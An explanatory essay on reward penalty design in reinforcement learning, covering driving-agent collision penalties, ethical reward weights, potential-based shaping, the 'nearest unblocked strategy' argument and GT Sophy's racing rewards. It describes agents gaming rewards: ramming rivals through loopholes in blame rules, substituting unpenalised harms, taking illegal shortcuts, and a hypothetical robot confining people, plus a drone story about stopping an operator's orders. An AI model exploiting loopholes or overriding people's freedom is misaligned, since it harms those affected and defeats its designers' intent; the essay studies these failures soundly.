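Here $r_t^{\text{prog}}$ is the progress reward, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the car's velocity and $c_w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for contact at 200 km/h is 100 times the penalty at 20 km/h. A fixed penalty is the same for a light scrape and a violent crash, so it gives the agent no reason to slow down before a contact that it can't avoid. With the new penalty, the agent's best lap on one track took 1 minute 15.913 seconds, while the fastest of more than 52,000 human players took 1 minute 16.062 seconds. The experiment is evidence about the size and form of penalties but not about the treatment of other people, because walls are not third parties.

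Under the larger fixed penalty, the agent probably learned to stand still before it could learn to drive well. Standing still was probably not the best policy, since a skilled driver can complete a lap without touching a wall. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) describe how this can happen in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. An untrained driving agent moves at random, so it hits things far more often than it reaches its goal. Most of its early experience links acceleration with penalties, so it may learn to freeze. They suggest more random exploration early in training, so that the agent also receives the reward for reaching its goal. Another option is to remove a crashed agent from the scene without a penalty, so that it loses only the chance to reach its goal.

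The threshold for the best policy can therefore differ from the threshold for an agent that is still learning. Suppose an unskilled corridor robot injures someone on 30% of its detours. Its expected return from going round is $4 - 0.3c$, which falls below 0 once the penalty $c$ passes about 13. With a penalty of 100, this robot stays on the dock and never practises going round. A skilled robot with a 1% injury rate would go round under the same penalty and earn 3 on average.

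### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

Designers who worry about freezing have a reason to keep penalties small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at how small they had become. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, usually in correspondence with the researchers involved. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three imagined trips:

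- In the crash trip, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.
- In the idle trip, the car stays parked.
- In the success trip, the car reaches its destination.

Nearly everyone would rank success first and the crash last. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre travelled and subtracted 0.00002 for complete collision damage. For a one-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues put the total reward at 501 points for crashing, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for succeeding. The penalty for complete damage would have to exceed about 501 points, or 25 million times its actual size, for staying parked to score higher than crashing.

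A car trained on this reward would have no incentive to crash, since arriving earns twice as much as crashing halfway. But a car that crashes halfway mainly loses the 500 points for the remaining metres, because a collision ends the episode. This loss is the same whether the car hits a lamp post or a child, and it shrinks to almost nothing near the destination.

Two rewards ranked the trips correctly. To find out how much risk they would accept, Knox and colleagues used an indifference point, the chance of success at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return. If $p$ is that chance and $G$ is the return of a trip, then

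$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Any car whose chance of success is above $p$ earns more reward by driving than by staying parked. A stricter reward moves $p$ closer to 1.

One of the two was a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds and returns −1. A crash halfway across returns −10.1. The indifference point is therefore

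$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835$$

A car that made about five successful crossings for every crash would earn as much as one that never moved. Knox and colleagues converted this ratio into a distance by counting each success as a full crossing and each crash as half of one. With a crossing of about 20 metres, the car would break even at one crash every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards had its break-even point at about one collision per kilometre. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers crash in the United States by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the ordinary crash rate for that age group. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

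These distances depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but errors in those assumptions are unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. The comparison implies that the drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. Holding a car at Isele's intersection to that standard would mean raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

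The way researchers designed the rewards probably explains part of the gap. Eight research teams described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. This method favours small penalties, because large ones make an untrained agent stop moving.

Knox and colleagues accept that a large collision penalty can stop learning, because an agent may correctly conclude that it drives too badly to be on the road and then never move. But they argue that no single lenient penalty solves this problem, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on the agent's current skill and has to grow as the agent improves. The reward is supposed to define the task, which doesn't change with the agent's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably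 well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it in stages to its true value.

The corridor robot shows how the second suggestion would work. At $c = 10$, the unskilled robot's detour returns 1, pushing returns −2 and staying returns 0, so the robot takes the detour and gets practice. Once its injury rate has fallen to 1%, the designer can raise $c$ to 100 and the robot will still take the detour. Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule but didn't test it. They left for future work the question of whether agents can, in practice, learn from a suitably strict reward.

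### The same test on a newer driving agent

Cornelisse and colleagues' driving agents are more recent, and their reward is simple enough for the same test. The agents learned by self-play in scenes taken from recordings of real traffic, with copies of one policy controlling up to 64 vehicles per scene and learning together. Each vehicle earned 1 for reaching its goal within nine seconds, and lost 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 for going off the road.

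The following figures are calculated from those weights and are not results of the study. A parked vehicle gets a return of 0, and a successful one gets 1. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a vehicle can crash halfway, still reach its goal and get 0.25. Under this reward too, then, the crash has a higher return than staying parked. If the crash stopped the vehicle for good, its return would be −0.75, correctly below that of staying parked, but the indifference point would be a success rate of only 0.43, or three successes for every four crashes.

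Like Knox and colleagues' test, this calculation leaves out discounting. Cornelisse and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, which shrinks the goal reward more than the penalty for an earlier crash. If the vehicle crashes halfway and reaches the goal at the last moment, its discounted return is about −0.07.

The agents drove far better than the calculation might suggest. In 10,000 scenes they had not trained on, an average of 0.44% of vehicles per scene collided, compared with 0.38% in training scenes, and 99.8% reached their goals. Excluding vehicles that started almost at their goals, the collision rate was about 0.5%.

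A weak penalty can work this well because most vehicles in these scenes could reach their goals without hitting anyone. A safe arrival returns 1 and an arrival with one collision returns 0.25, so even a small penalty favours the safe route. Knox's test instead compares crashing with staying parked, which matters when there is no safe way to drive.

Some vehicles did have to choose between colliding and missing their goal. Cornelisse and colleagues found that agents with distant goals collided more often because they tried to squeeze past other vehicles before time ran out. If a vehicle can arrive in time only by hitting another, colliding earns a total reward of 0.25 and holding back earns 0. The collision penalty would have to exceed 1 for holding back to earn more. Other failures had different causes, including crowded intersections and the rarity of roundabouts in the training data.

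Each scene lasted only nine seconds, so even a low collision rate per scene meant about one crash every 30 minutes of driving. Human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. The scenes left out pedestrians and cyclists, so the study measured harm only to other vehicles.

### The smallest weight that guarantees good behaviour

A designer who has a complete model of the task can calculate a sufficient penalty instead of finding it by trial and error. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) splits the reward into a task part and an ethical part and multiplies the ethical part by a weight. The ethical part penalises breaking norms and rewards praiseworthy acts. In the paper, a policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either the penalties or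 the rewards in the ethical part.

Their theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions and at least one ethical policy. For every such task, some finite weight on the ethical part of the reward makes all the best policies ethical, and these policies also earn as much task reward as any ethical policy can. Any unethical policy scores worse than some ethical one on the ethical part, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall. The proof only needs to consider policies that always choose the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, so the largest weight any of them requires is enough for all. The theorem assumes that the designer has already put the right things into the ethical part.

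Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The ethical part of the reward subtracts 10 for throwing the rubbish at another walker and adds 10 for putting it in a bin. Three policies are each the best for some weight on the ethical part.

| Policy | Task return | Penalty for throwing | Reward for binning | Best when the weight is |
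|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the walker | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Spare the walker but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The corridor's threshold formula gives both switching points. Sparing the walker lowers task return by 2.40 and avoids a penalty of 10, so the first is 0.24. Using the bin lowers task return by a further 1.68 and gains 2.4, so the second is 0.7. The agent therefore starts sparing the walker well before it starts using the bin. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several moral values at once. In its example, an autonomous vehicle's behaviour depended on the ranking of safety, comfort and achievement, the vehicle's own objective.

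The switching points in the table apply at the start of the game, and a penalty that is large enough then may be too small later. Suppose the corridor robot is one step from its destination when a bystander appears in front of it. Pushing through now takes 1 step and returns 9. Backing out to the dock and taking the safe detour takes 7 steps and returns 3. The threshold has risen from 4 to 6, so a penalty of 5 protects a bystander whom the robot sees from the dock but not one who appears at the last moment.

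In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) found a larger effect of this kind. In her simulation, a robot carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. It can knock people off, and people can fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. Using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, she found that a weight of 0.53 was enough if the robot always began at its usual starting point, but a guarantee for every possible state required 3.56.

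The higher figure came from a single state, in which the robot is about to deliver the parcel and has to turn back to rescue people who are drowning. A made-up example shows why this state requires a larger weight. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a rescue gives a reward of $w$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One step from the destination, an immediate delivery is worth 0.9. Turning back means a rescue after 10 steps and a delivery after 20, which is worth $0.35w + 0.12$, so $w$ must exceed about 2.2. If the robot is instead 12 steps from the destination and can make the rescue after 10 steps and the delivery after 16, a weight of about 0.28 is enough, because the rescue delays the delivery by only 4 steps.

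Dargasz trained an agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the guaranteed value. In 1,000 test episodes it always delivered the parcel, pushed nobody off the bridge and made a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in. A weight can therefore work well in ordinary episodes without being large enough for every state, and the unusual states may be the ones that matter for rare but serious harms.

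The required weight also depends on the map. It was 1.95 on Dargasz's original map, but rose to 2.2 when she made people fall in from a bridge instead of the shore, and to 2.49 when she moved a person blocking the left bridge to the right one. A designer therefore can't calculate a weight that is sure to be sufficient without listing every map in advance.

A very large weight creates a different problem, because it gives the ethical part strict priority over the task. On another of Dargasz's maps, a person in the water couldn't get out but was in no danger of drowning. A slightly longer route to them would have let the robot deliver its parcel on the way, but the agent took the shortest route. When Dargasz placed the agent next to the delivery point, it walked around the delivery square. She attributes this to the training set-up, in which a delivery ended the episode, so the agent could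 no longer rescue anyone.

### Penalties that cancel out

Some penalties have no threshold at all, because they leave the best policy unchanged at any size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified this class while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. A designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

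$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If a state has a negative potential and its neighbours have a potential of zero, the agent receives a penalty on entering it and an offsetting reward on leaving. Over a whole episode, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only the first state's potential remains, provided the final state's potential is zero. The agent can't choose where it starts, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

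We can check this in the corridor by giving the bystander's square a potential of −5 and every other state a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 1$. The robot enters the square on its first step and leaves it on its second.

| Reward for pushing through | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Penalty of 5 with a refund | −6 | 14 | 8 |
| Penalty of 5 without a refund | −6 | 9 | 3 |

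Going round returns 4 in all three cases. The robot goes round only when there is no refund, and raising the refunded penalty to 5 million would make no difference. Discounting doesn't change this, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the robot loses 4.95 on entering and gains 5 one step later, which is discounted to 4.95.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further knowledge of the task, a designer can be sure of preserving the best policy only by adding potential-based rewards or multiplying all rewards by a positive number. This is a reason to use potentials when the only aim is to speed up learning, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) still treats the 1999 result as the field's main breakthrough. But a penalty meant to protect a bystander has to change which policy is best, so its designer has reason to avoid potentials.

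A designer can accidentally write a penalty that gives back the points it takes away. The CARLA reward subtracted 2 times the change in how much of the car overlapped the pavement, so a car lost 2 points when it drove fully onto the pavement and regained them when it drove off. With no discounting, the term is exactly a potential-based reward, so it can't discourage a car from cutting across the pavement as long as the car is back on the road before the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a car that spends ten steps on the pavement loses about 0.19 points overall, less than it earns for driving 20 centimetres.

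## Penalties on specific actions

A large penalty that the agent can't win back may still fail to protect the bystander if it applies to only one way of harming them. Suppose the corridor robot's designer penalises pushing, but the robot also has a loud horn. Sounding the horn takes one step and startles the bystander, who falls and is injured. The robot then drives past in two more steps, for a total of three steps and a return of 7. The penalty on pushing doesn't apply because the robot never touches anyone.

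| Penalty on pushing | Push through | Use the horn | Go round | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 4 | Push through |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 4 | Push through |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | Use the horn |
| 4,000 | −3,992 | 7 | 4 | Use the horn |

Once the penalty on pushing exceeds 1, the robot stops pushing and uses the horn instead. It never takes the detour, however large the penalty, because the horn returns 7 and the detour returns 4, and the penalty changes neither return.

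The penalty lowers the value of one action but doesn't remove the incentive to cause harm. The robot pushed because this saved 4 steps compared with the detour, and using the horn still saves 3. A designer who counts pushes will see them fall to zero and may conclude that the penalty works, even though the robot injures the bystander as often as before.

As before, let $G_s$ be the highest return from policies that don't harm the person. Let $G_u$ be the highest return from policies that harm the person without using any listed act. If $G_u > G_s$, no penalty on the listed acts will protect the person.

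The designer can add the horn to the list, with a penalty above 3. If the robot can also switch off the corridor lights and wait for the bystander to stumble out of the way, which takes 5 steps and returns 5, the designer must add that act too. A harmful act that takes 8 steps can be left off, because it returns only 2 and the robot does better by going round. But if building work lengthens the detour to 9 steps, going round returns only 1, and the 8-step act becomes the robot's best choice. A change in the surroundings can therefore make a sufficient list too short, even though the robot and its reward stay the same.

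### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. The article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on the explanatory website Arbital, states that if designers penalize the highest-scoring option, the next-best option may be a very similar one that the penalty just fails to cover.

The article illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then considers cocaine, and later a new drug that is on nobody's list. After further patches it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. In symbols, the programmers replace the objective $U_i$ with

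$$U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x)$$

where $x$ is a possible course of action and $P_i$ is a penalty that covers the bad behaviour they have just seen. Each patch works for a while, because the best option that the AI can currently find is acceptable. Then the AI's range of options grows, and the best option under $U_{i+1}$ turns out to be a close relative of the one they blocked.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that can lead from a blocked option to a similar one. The second is that the designers can't give the AI an exact definition of what they value. The third, which matters most here, is that the domain is rich, meaning that the blocked option has too many similar alternatives for anyone to be sure of describing them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich. A designer who wants an agent to avoid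 the centre square can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to it. The corridor was just as simple while the robot had only three options, so a penalty on pushing was enough.

An agent that maximises its return takes the best remaining option, whether or not it resembles the blocked one, so the word "nearest" is slightly misleading. Similar acts often make good substitutes because they tend to achieve the same thing, but the drone in Hamilton's story replaced killing a person with destroying a tower. The two acts had little in common except that both stopped the operator's orders.

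Arbital suggests listing what the AI may do, instead of what it may not, so that a new option stays unavailable until somebody approves it. A commenter named Paul agrees with much of the article's reasoning, but thinks people probably won't build systems that maximise something and rule out bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He may be right about a very capable AI pursuing human happiness. But engineers do build narrower systems this way, and one of them provides the best-documented case of an agent getting round penalties on particular kinds of harm to others.

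### GT Sophy and the problem of fault

Sony AI trained the agent GT Sophy to race against people in the driving game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's reward as a hand-tuned sum of several terms. The main term rewards each metre of progress along the track. An agent rewarded only for progress could learn to follow a fast opponent and collect rewards without risking a pass, so the researchers added a passing reward for every metre gained on a nearby rival and an equal loss for every metre the rival gained back.

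The passing reward covers rivals from 40 metres ahead of the agent to 20 metres behind it, so a complete pass earns the reward for gaining 60 metres. The agent earns this whether it drives cleanly past a rival or knocks the rival off the road. This gives it an incentive to ram, much as the shorter route gives the corridor robot an incentive to push.

The other drivers are third parties only in a loose sense. The agent's task includes overtaking them, though not crashing into them, and a crash in a video game injures nobody. The case is still useful because skilled people raced against the agent and judged how it treated them.

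*Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an earlier agent for the same game that was penalised for any contact with another car. Its designers adjusted the size of the penalty to balance aggressive overtaking against the risk of collisions. GT Sophy's developers also began by penalising their agent for every collision it was involved in, according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022). In their first tests against strong drivers from Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars or giving way when they approached.

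One reason was that the agent lost points for collisions that other drivers caused, so it had reason to avoid anyone who might hit it. To make the effect clearer, the team trained an agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone. Unlike the earlier agent that stood still to avoid touching walls, this one resumed driving because it could earn progress rewards on an empty track without risking a collision.

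The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The game detects when two cars touch, but not who was to blame or whether the contact deserves a penalty. In a race, human judges called stewards decide both. The rules are ambiguous, and stewards also consider the context, such as the contact's immediate effect on the cars.

Sony's researchers first considered training a classifier to assign blame for collisions from labelled examples, but they had too few examples. They instead wrote rules by hand, based on those examples and on conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, but according to Sony AI, every one produced an agent that found loopholes and could hit an opponent without losing points. Wurman and colleagues report that the more accurately the team tried to model blame, the more aggressive its agents became, and that stewards and test drivers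 judged them much too aggressive.

Suppose, for example, that under the reward rule, the car behind is blamed for every collision between a leading and a following car. The agent can then swerve in front of a rival and brake, so that the rival hits it from behind and gets the blame, while the agent keeps its place. If the designer adds an exception for sudden braking, the agent can brake a little more gently. The agent doesn't need to understand the rule to find such a loophole. During training it tries many ways of driving near other cars, and the ones that gain ground without a penalty become more frequent.

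Just over a week before its first public event, the team tested its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best racers. The agents rammed opponents and aggressively blocked anyone who tried to pass. The feedback was that the agents would be "thrown out for poor sportsmanship" in a real event. Sony AI attributes the failure to the same kind of loopholes.

This is good evidence that substitution happens in practice, but it comes from the developers themselves, who don't report the rejected rules or the number of collisions under each one. Readers also can't tell from this account whether the rules had loopholes or the penalties were too small, since an agent could gain by ramming in either case.

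### A small penalty for every collision

In the remaining week the team stopped relying on blame alone. The new reward had a small penalty for any collision and larger ones for especially bad collisions. Wurman and colleagues define three terms, which in simplified notation are

$$R_c = -\max_i k_i \qquad R_r = -\sum_i k_i f_i \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2 \qquad R_{uc} = -\max_i u_i$$

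Each term has its own weight in the total reward. The symbol $k_i$ is 1 when the agent's car collides with rival $i$ and 0 otherwise, $f_i$ is 1 when that rival is ahead of the agent, and $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the two cars' velocities.

The any-collision penalty, $R_c$, is a fixed amount for any contact. The rear-end penalty, $R_r$, grows with the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities, much as the wall penalty that Fuchs and colleagues used grows with the square of speed. The researchers included $R_r$ because rear-ending was one of the more common ways to make an opponent lose control.

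The team used the unsporting-collision penalty, $R_{uc}$, only for the Circuit de la Sarthe, a fast track where a larger penalty for any collision had made the agent very timid. In this penalty, $u_i$ is 1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a rival on a straight, or if it is in any collision in a curve except one where the rival hit it from behind.

The next table applies these definitions to five incidents at Sarthe.

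| Incident | Any collision | Rear end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs into the back of a rival on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rival cuts in front on a straight and brakes, and the agent can't avoid hitting it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rival runs into the back of the agent | Yes | No | No |
| In a curve, a rival slightly behind the agent turns into its side | Yes | No | Yes |
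| The agent forces a rival off the road without touching it | No | No | No |

The larger penalties only roughly match fault. In two of the incidents the rival is to blame, yet the agent loses as many points as if it had caused a similar collision itself. The any-collision penalty works more like an outcome penalty on contact than an action penalty, because a rival can trigger it while the agent does nothing wrong. This helps to explain how it closed the loopholes, since every way of ramming a car involves touching it. The agent still isn't penalized for forcing a rival off the road without contact, because all three terms require a collision.

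The any-collision penalty had made agents timid a few months earlier. Sony AI says this didn't happen again because the agents had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents. Skill mattered for the same reason in the corridor, where a penalty that kept an unskilled robot on its dock didn't stop a skilled one from leaving.

The team tested the effect of opponents in a separate experiment, training five agents against each of three sets of opponents. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later faced more varied opponents. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best on both team score and collisions. The same penalties can therefore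 make an agent timid or dangerous, depending on its training opponents.

Wurman and colleagues also tested what the penalties contributed by training versions of the later October agent without the any-collision penalty, and versions without any car-collision penalties. Each version raced at Sarthe in teams of four against copies of the October agent. The agents became markedly more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged all the reduced versions much too unsportsmanlike. The version without the any-collision penalty still lost points for rear-ending and unsporting contact, so penalties on the most obvious bad acts weren't enough on their own. This comparison is more informative than the final week of training, when the team changed several settings at once and hand-picked the best agents.

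### The races of July and October 2021

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of Japan's best Gran Turismo players. The humans won by 86 points to 70 over three races, the last of which, at Sarthe, counted double. According to Sony AI, the agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans received one infraction.

Accounts differ on why the GT Sophy team lost. Jalopnik's *Sony Trained An AI To Be So Good At Gran Turismo* reports that GT Sophy cars won two of the three races, and suggests that aggressive driving was the problem. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that the team lost because its agents were "not aggressive enough and timid". The researchers gave more detail in Nature's *Peer Review File*, their published correspondence with the paper's reviewers. At one point at Sarthe, the agent slowed down and moved over to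 let Tomoaki Yamanaka pass. It also made poor starts and failed to catch cars 50 to 70 metres ahead.

The accounts are compatible, because an agent can be too aggressive in one situation and too timid in another. If the designer can adjust only one penalty, no setting works well for such an agent, because raising the penalty to reduce the aggression makes the timidity worse, and lowering it does the reverse.

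Before the rematch, Sony's researchers enlarged the neural network, improved the training scenarios and opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. On 21 October the agents won by 104 points to 52, but they didn't drive more cleanly than the humans. At Sarthe, which had the most incidents, stewards gave the agents two penalties for excessive contact and the humans one penalty and two warnings.

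The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because eight cars accelerated together into a tight sequence of bends. The researchers tried many versions of the reward before they found an agent that could start in a way the test drivers accepted without losing too many places. In the race, this agent drove the first 2,100 metres, then a slightly more competitive one took over. Even so, the leading GT Sophy collided with a human driver in the first bends and slid off the track. It fell to last place but recovered to win.

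The counts are too small to show which side drove better. A committee also reviewed candidate agents for speed and behaviour, and test drivers raced against the finalists. Some of the good behaviour may have come from people rejecting badly behaved agents rather than from training.

### Collision penalties in later agents

Later agents for Gran Turismo 7, the next game in the series, kept the combination of a general penalty and a more selective one. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists both for a later GT Sophy. The general one is a constant penalty for any collision with another car. The selective one uses a complex rule meant to determine fault and, if the agent's car is to blame, subtracts the square of the difference between the cars' velocities. The developers returned to modelling fault, but an agent that causes a collision the fault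 rule misses still receives the constant penalty.

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, use a similar pair without a test of fault. Their agent sees the track through a camera view and gets information about its own motion, but receives no exact positions for its rivals. Its reward has these weights, among others:

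| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress along the track | 1 per metre |
| Ground gained on a nearby rival | 3 per metre |
| Any contact with another car | −6 |
| Contact, scaled by speed | −0.5 times the squared speed difference |

These weights can be used to estimate the reward for a pass that involves contact. The estimate is not a result from the study, and it assumes that speeds are in metres per second and ignores discounting. A complete pass from 40 metres behind to 20 metres ahead earns 180 from the overtaking term. A single step of contact at a speed difference of 5 metres per second incurs a penalty of $6 + 0.5 \times 25 = 18.5$. A pass with one such bump therefore earns 161.5, which is less than a clean pass but far more than staying behind. The penalties favour a clean pass when the agent can find one, but they are much too small to make it hold back when bumping is the only way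 past.

In tests against 19 built-in drivers, this agent spent more time in contact with other cars at Sarthe than a human champion did. Lee and colleagues attributed this to chance events at the crowded first corner. GT Sophy, which knows where its rivals are, had less contact there; a penalty on contact works only as well as the agent can predict contact.

Designers still adjust these weights to change how an agent behaves. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the same default weight for the speed-based penalty. In its experiments on controlling how aggressive or timid an agent is, the researchers used learning to set the weights for collisions and overtaking.

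Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, write the whole reward. They told it that the agent should win races, obey standard racing rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on up to five of them. A second model picked the best agent using video and driving data, and one of the researchers wrote comments on that agent to guide the next round.

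A final agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The researchers had to include time off the course because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, which a measure of collisions alone would miss. They ran each version of the system ten times.

| Version of the system | Valid agents | Better average place than GT Sophy |
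|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The language model included a collision penalty in all 200 reward functions from the first version, but getting the terms and weights right was harder. Agents developed without a person's comments tended to exceed the limits on collisions and time off the course. In another test, the researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward until its scores for a sample of driving almost perfectly matched those of a good reward. The retrained agent finished in better places but collided more. Two rewards can therefore give similar scores to driving the designer has already seen and still lead to different numbers of collisions after training.

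### The case for action penalties

Action penalties remain common because they have practical advantages over penalties that depend on later harm. They arrive immediately, so discounting doesn't shrink them. With GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896 per tenth of a second, a penalty that arrived 30 seconds after a collision would count for only 4% of its size. The agent can also more easily learn which act led to an immediate penalty. However, an immediate penalty can't take into account what happens afterward. The blame rules that failed in the racing case were immediate, whereas a steward can watch what happens to the other car before deciding.

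An action penalty also requires no forecast of consequences while the agent is running. The rear-end penalty applies whether or not the other driver loses control. The designers made the forecast in advance, when they judged that hitting a car from behind often makes it spin. If their judgement is wrong for some situation, the penalty is wrong there too. For example, a penalty on the corridor robot's horn would also apply to a warning that stops someone from stepping into its path.

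It is usually easy to check that an act occurred and was penalized correctly, but this doesn't show that the penalty targets the right thing. The any-collision penalty needs only a signal that two cars have touched, and the rear-end penalty also needs their positions and velocities. A second engineer could replay the race and confirm every deduction. But the designers cared about fault and sportsmanship, which nobody could determine directly from the game's data. The rules they wrote for those were also easy to compute, yet the agents still drove badly.

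Action penalties work where designers can list every harmful act and make each penalty large enough to deter it. This is realistic for a machine with few controls in a simple setting. Designers can sometimes make it realistic by removing options, such as by building the corridor robot without a horn. In racing, nobody could list every unfair manoeuvre. The developers made progress by penalising contact, which all ramming involves, but blocking and crowding without contact went unpenalised.

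## Penalties on harmful outcomes

A designer who can't list every way the robot might hurt the bystander can penalise the injury instead. For example, the corridor robot could lose 5 points whenever someone is injured, whatever the cause.

| Choice | Return with no penalty | Return with an injury penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Push through | 8 | 3 |
| Use the horn | 7 | 2 |
| Switch off the lights and wait | 5 | 0 |
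| Go round | 4 | 4 |
| Stay on the dock | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the detour, which beats all three harmful options at any injury penalty above 4. The detour also beats any other way of causing the same injury that would return 8 or less without the penalty, so the designer doesn't have to think of those ways in advance. If building work lengthens the detour to 9 steps, the penalty has to exceed 7, but the description of the harm stays the same. The robot can still sound its horn as a warning.

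Textbooks contain similar advice about rewards in general. In their standard introduction to reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should do it. Their example is a chess program, which should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up. It can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. A reward for a clean floor would give it no reason to do this. In both examples, rewarding a method means relying on the designer's guess about what leads to the goal, and during training the agent tends to find the cases where that guess is wrong.

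The advice still allows a designer to penalise steps on the way to an outcome. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising bad steps and rewarding the outcome. The agent needs the outcome reward to learn the task, because it can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Agents trained on the penalty alone didn't complete the task in any run.

### Controlling other people to prevent harm

An outcome penalty also applies to injuries the robot did not cause. Suppose a cyclist is about to ride down the corridor and will hit the bystander unless the robot locks the corridor door, which takes 4 extra steps. Each injury subtracts 5 points from the robot's reward.

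| Choice | Return before the penalty | Injuries | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Go round | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Lock the cyclist out and push through | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Lock the cyclist out and go round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the dock | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The robot locks the cyclist out because 0 is higher than −1. In this example, the robot pushes if the penalty is below 4 and locks the door if the penalty is above 4, so no penalty makes it go round.

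Many people would be glad that the robot stopped the collision, but the same calculation gives it a reason to control people who are very unlikely to hurt anyone. If a passer-by has a probability $q$ of causing an injury, the robot gains by spending 4 steps on locking them out whenever $qc$ is more than 4. At a penalty of $c = 4{,}000$, it would lock out anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury. Locking the bystander in a side room would work as well as locking everyone else out, and the reward includes no penalty for the loss of freedom in either case.

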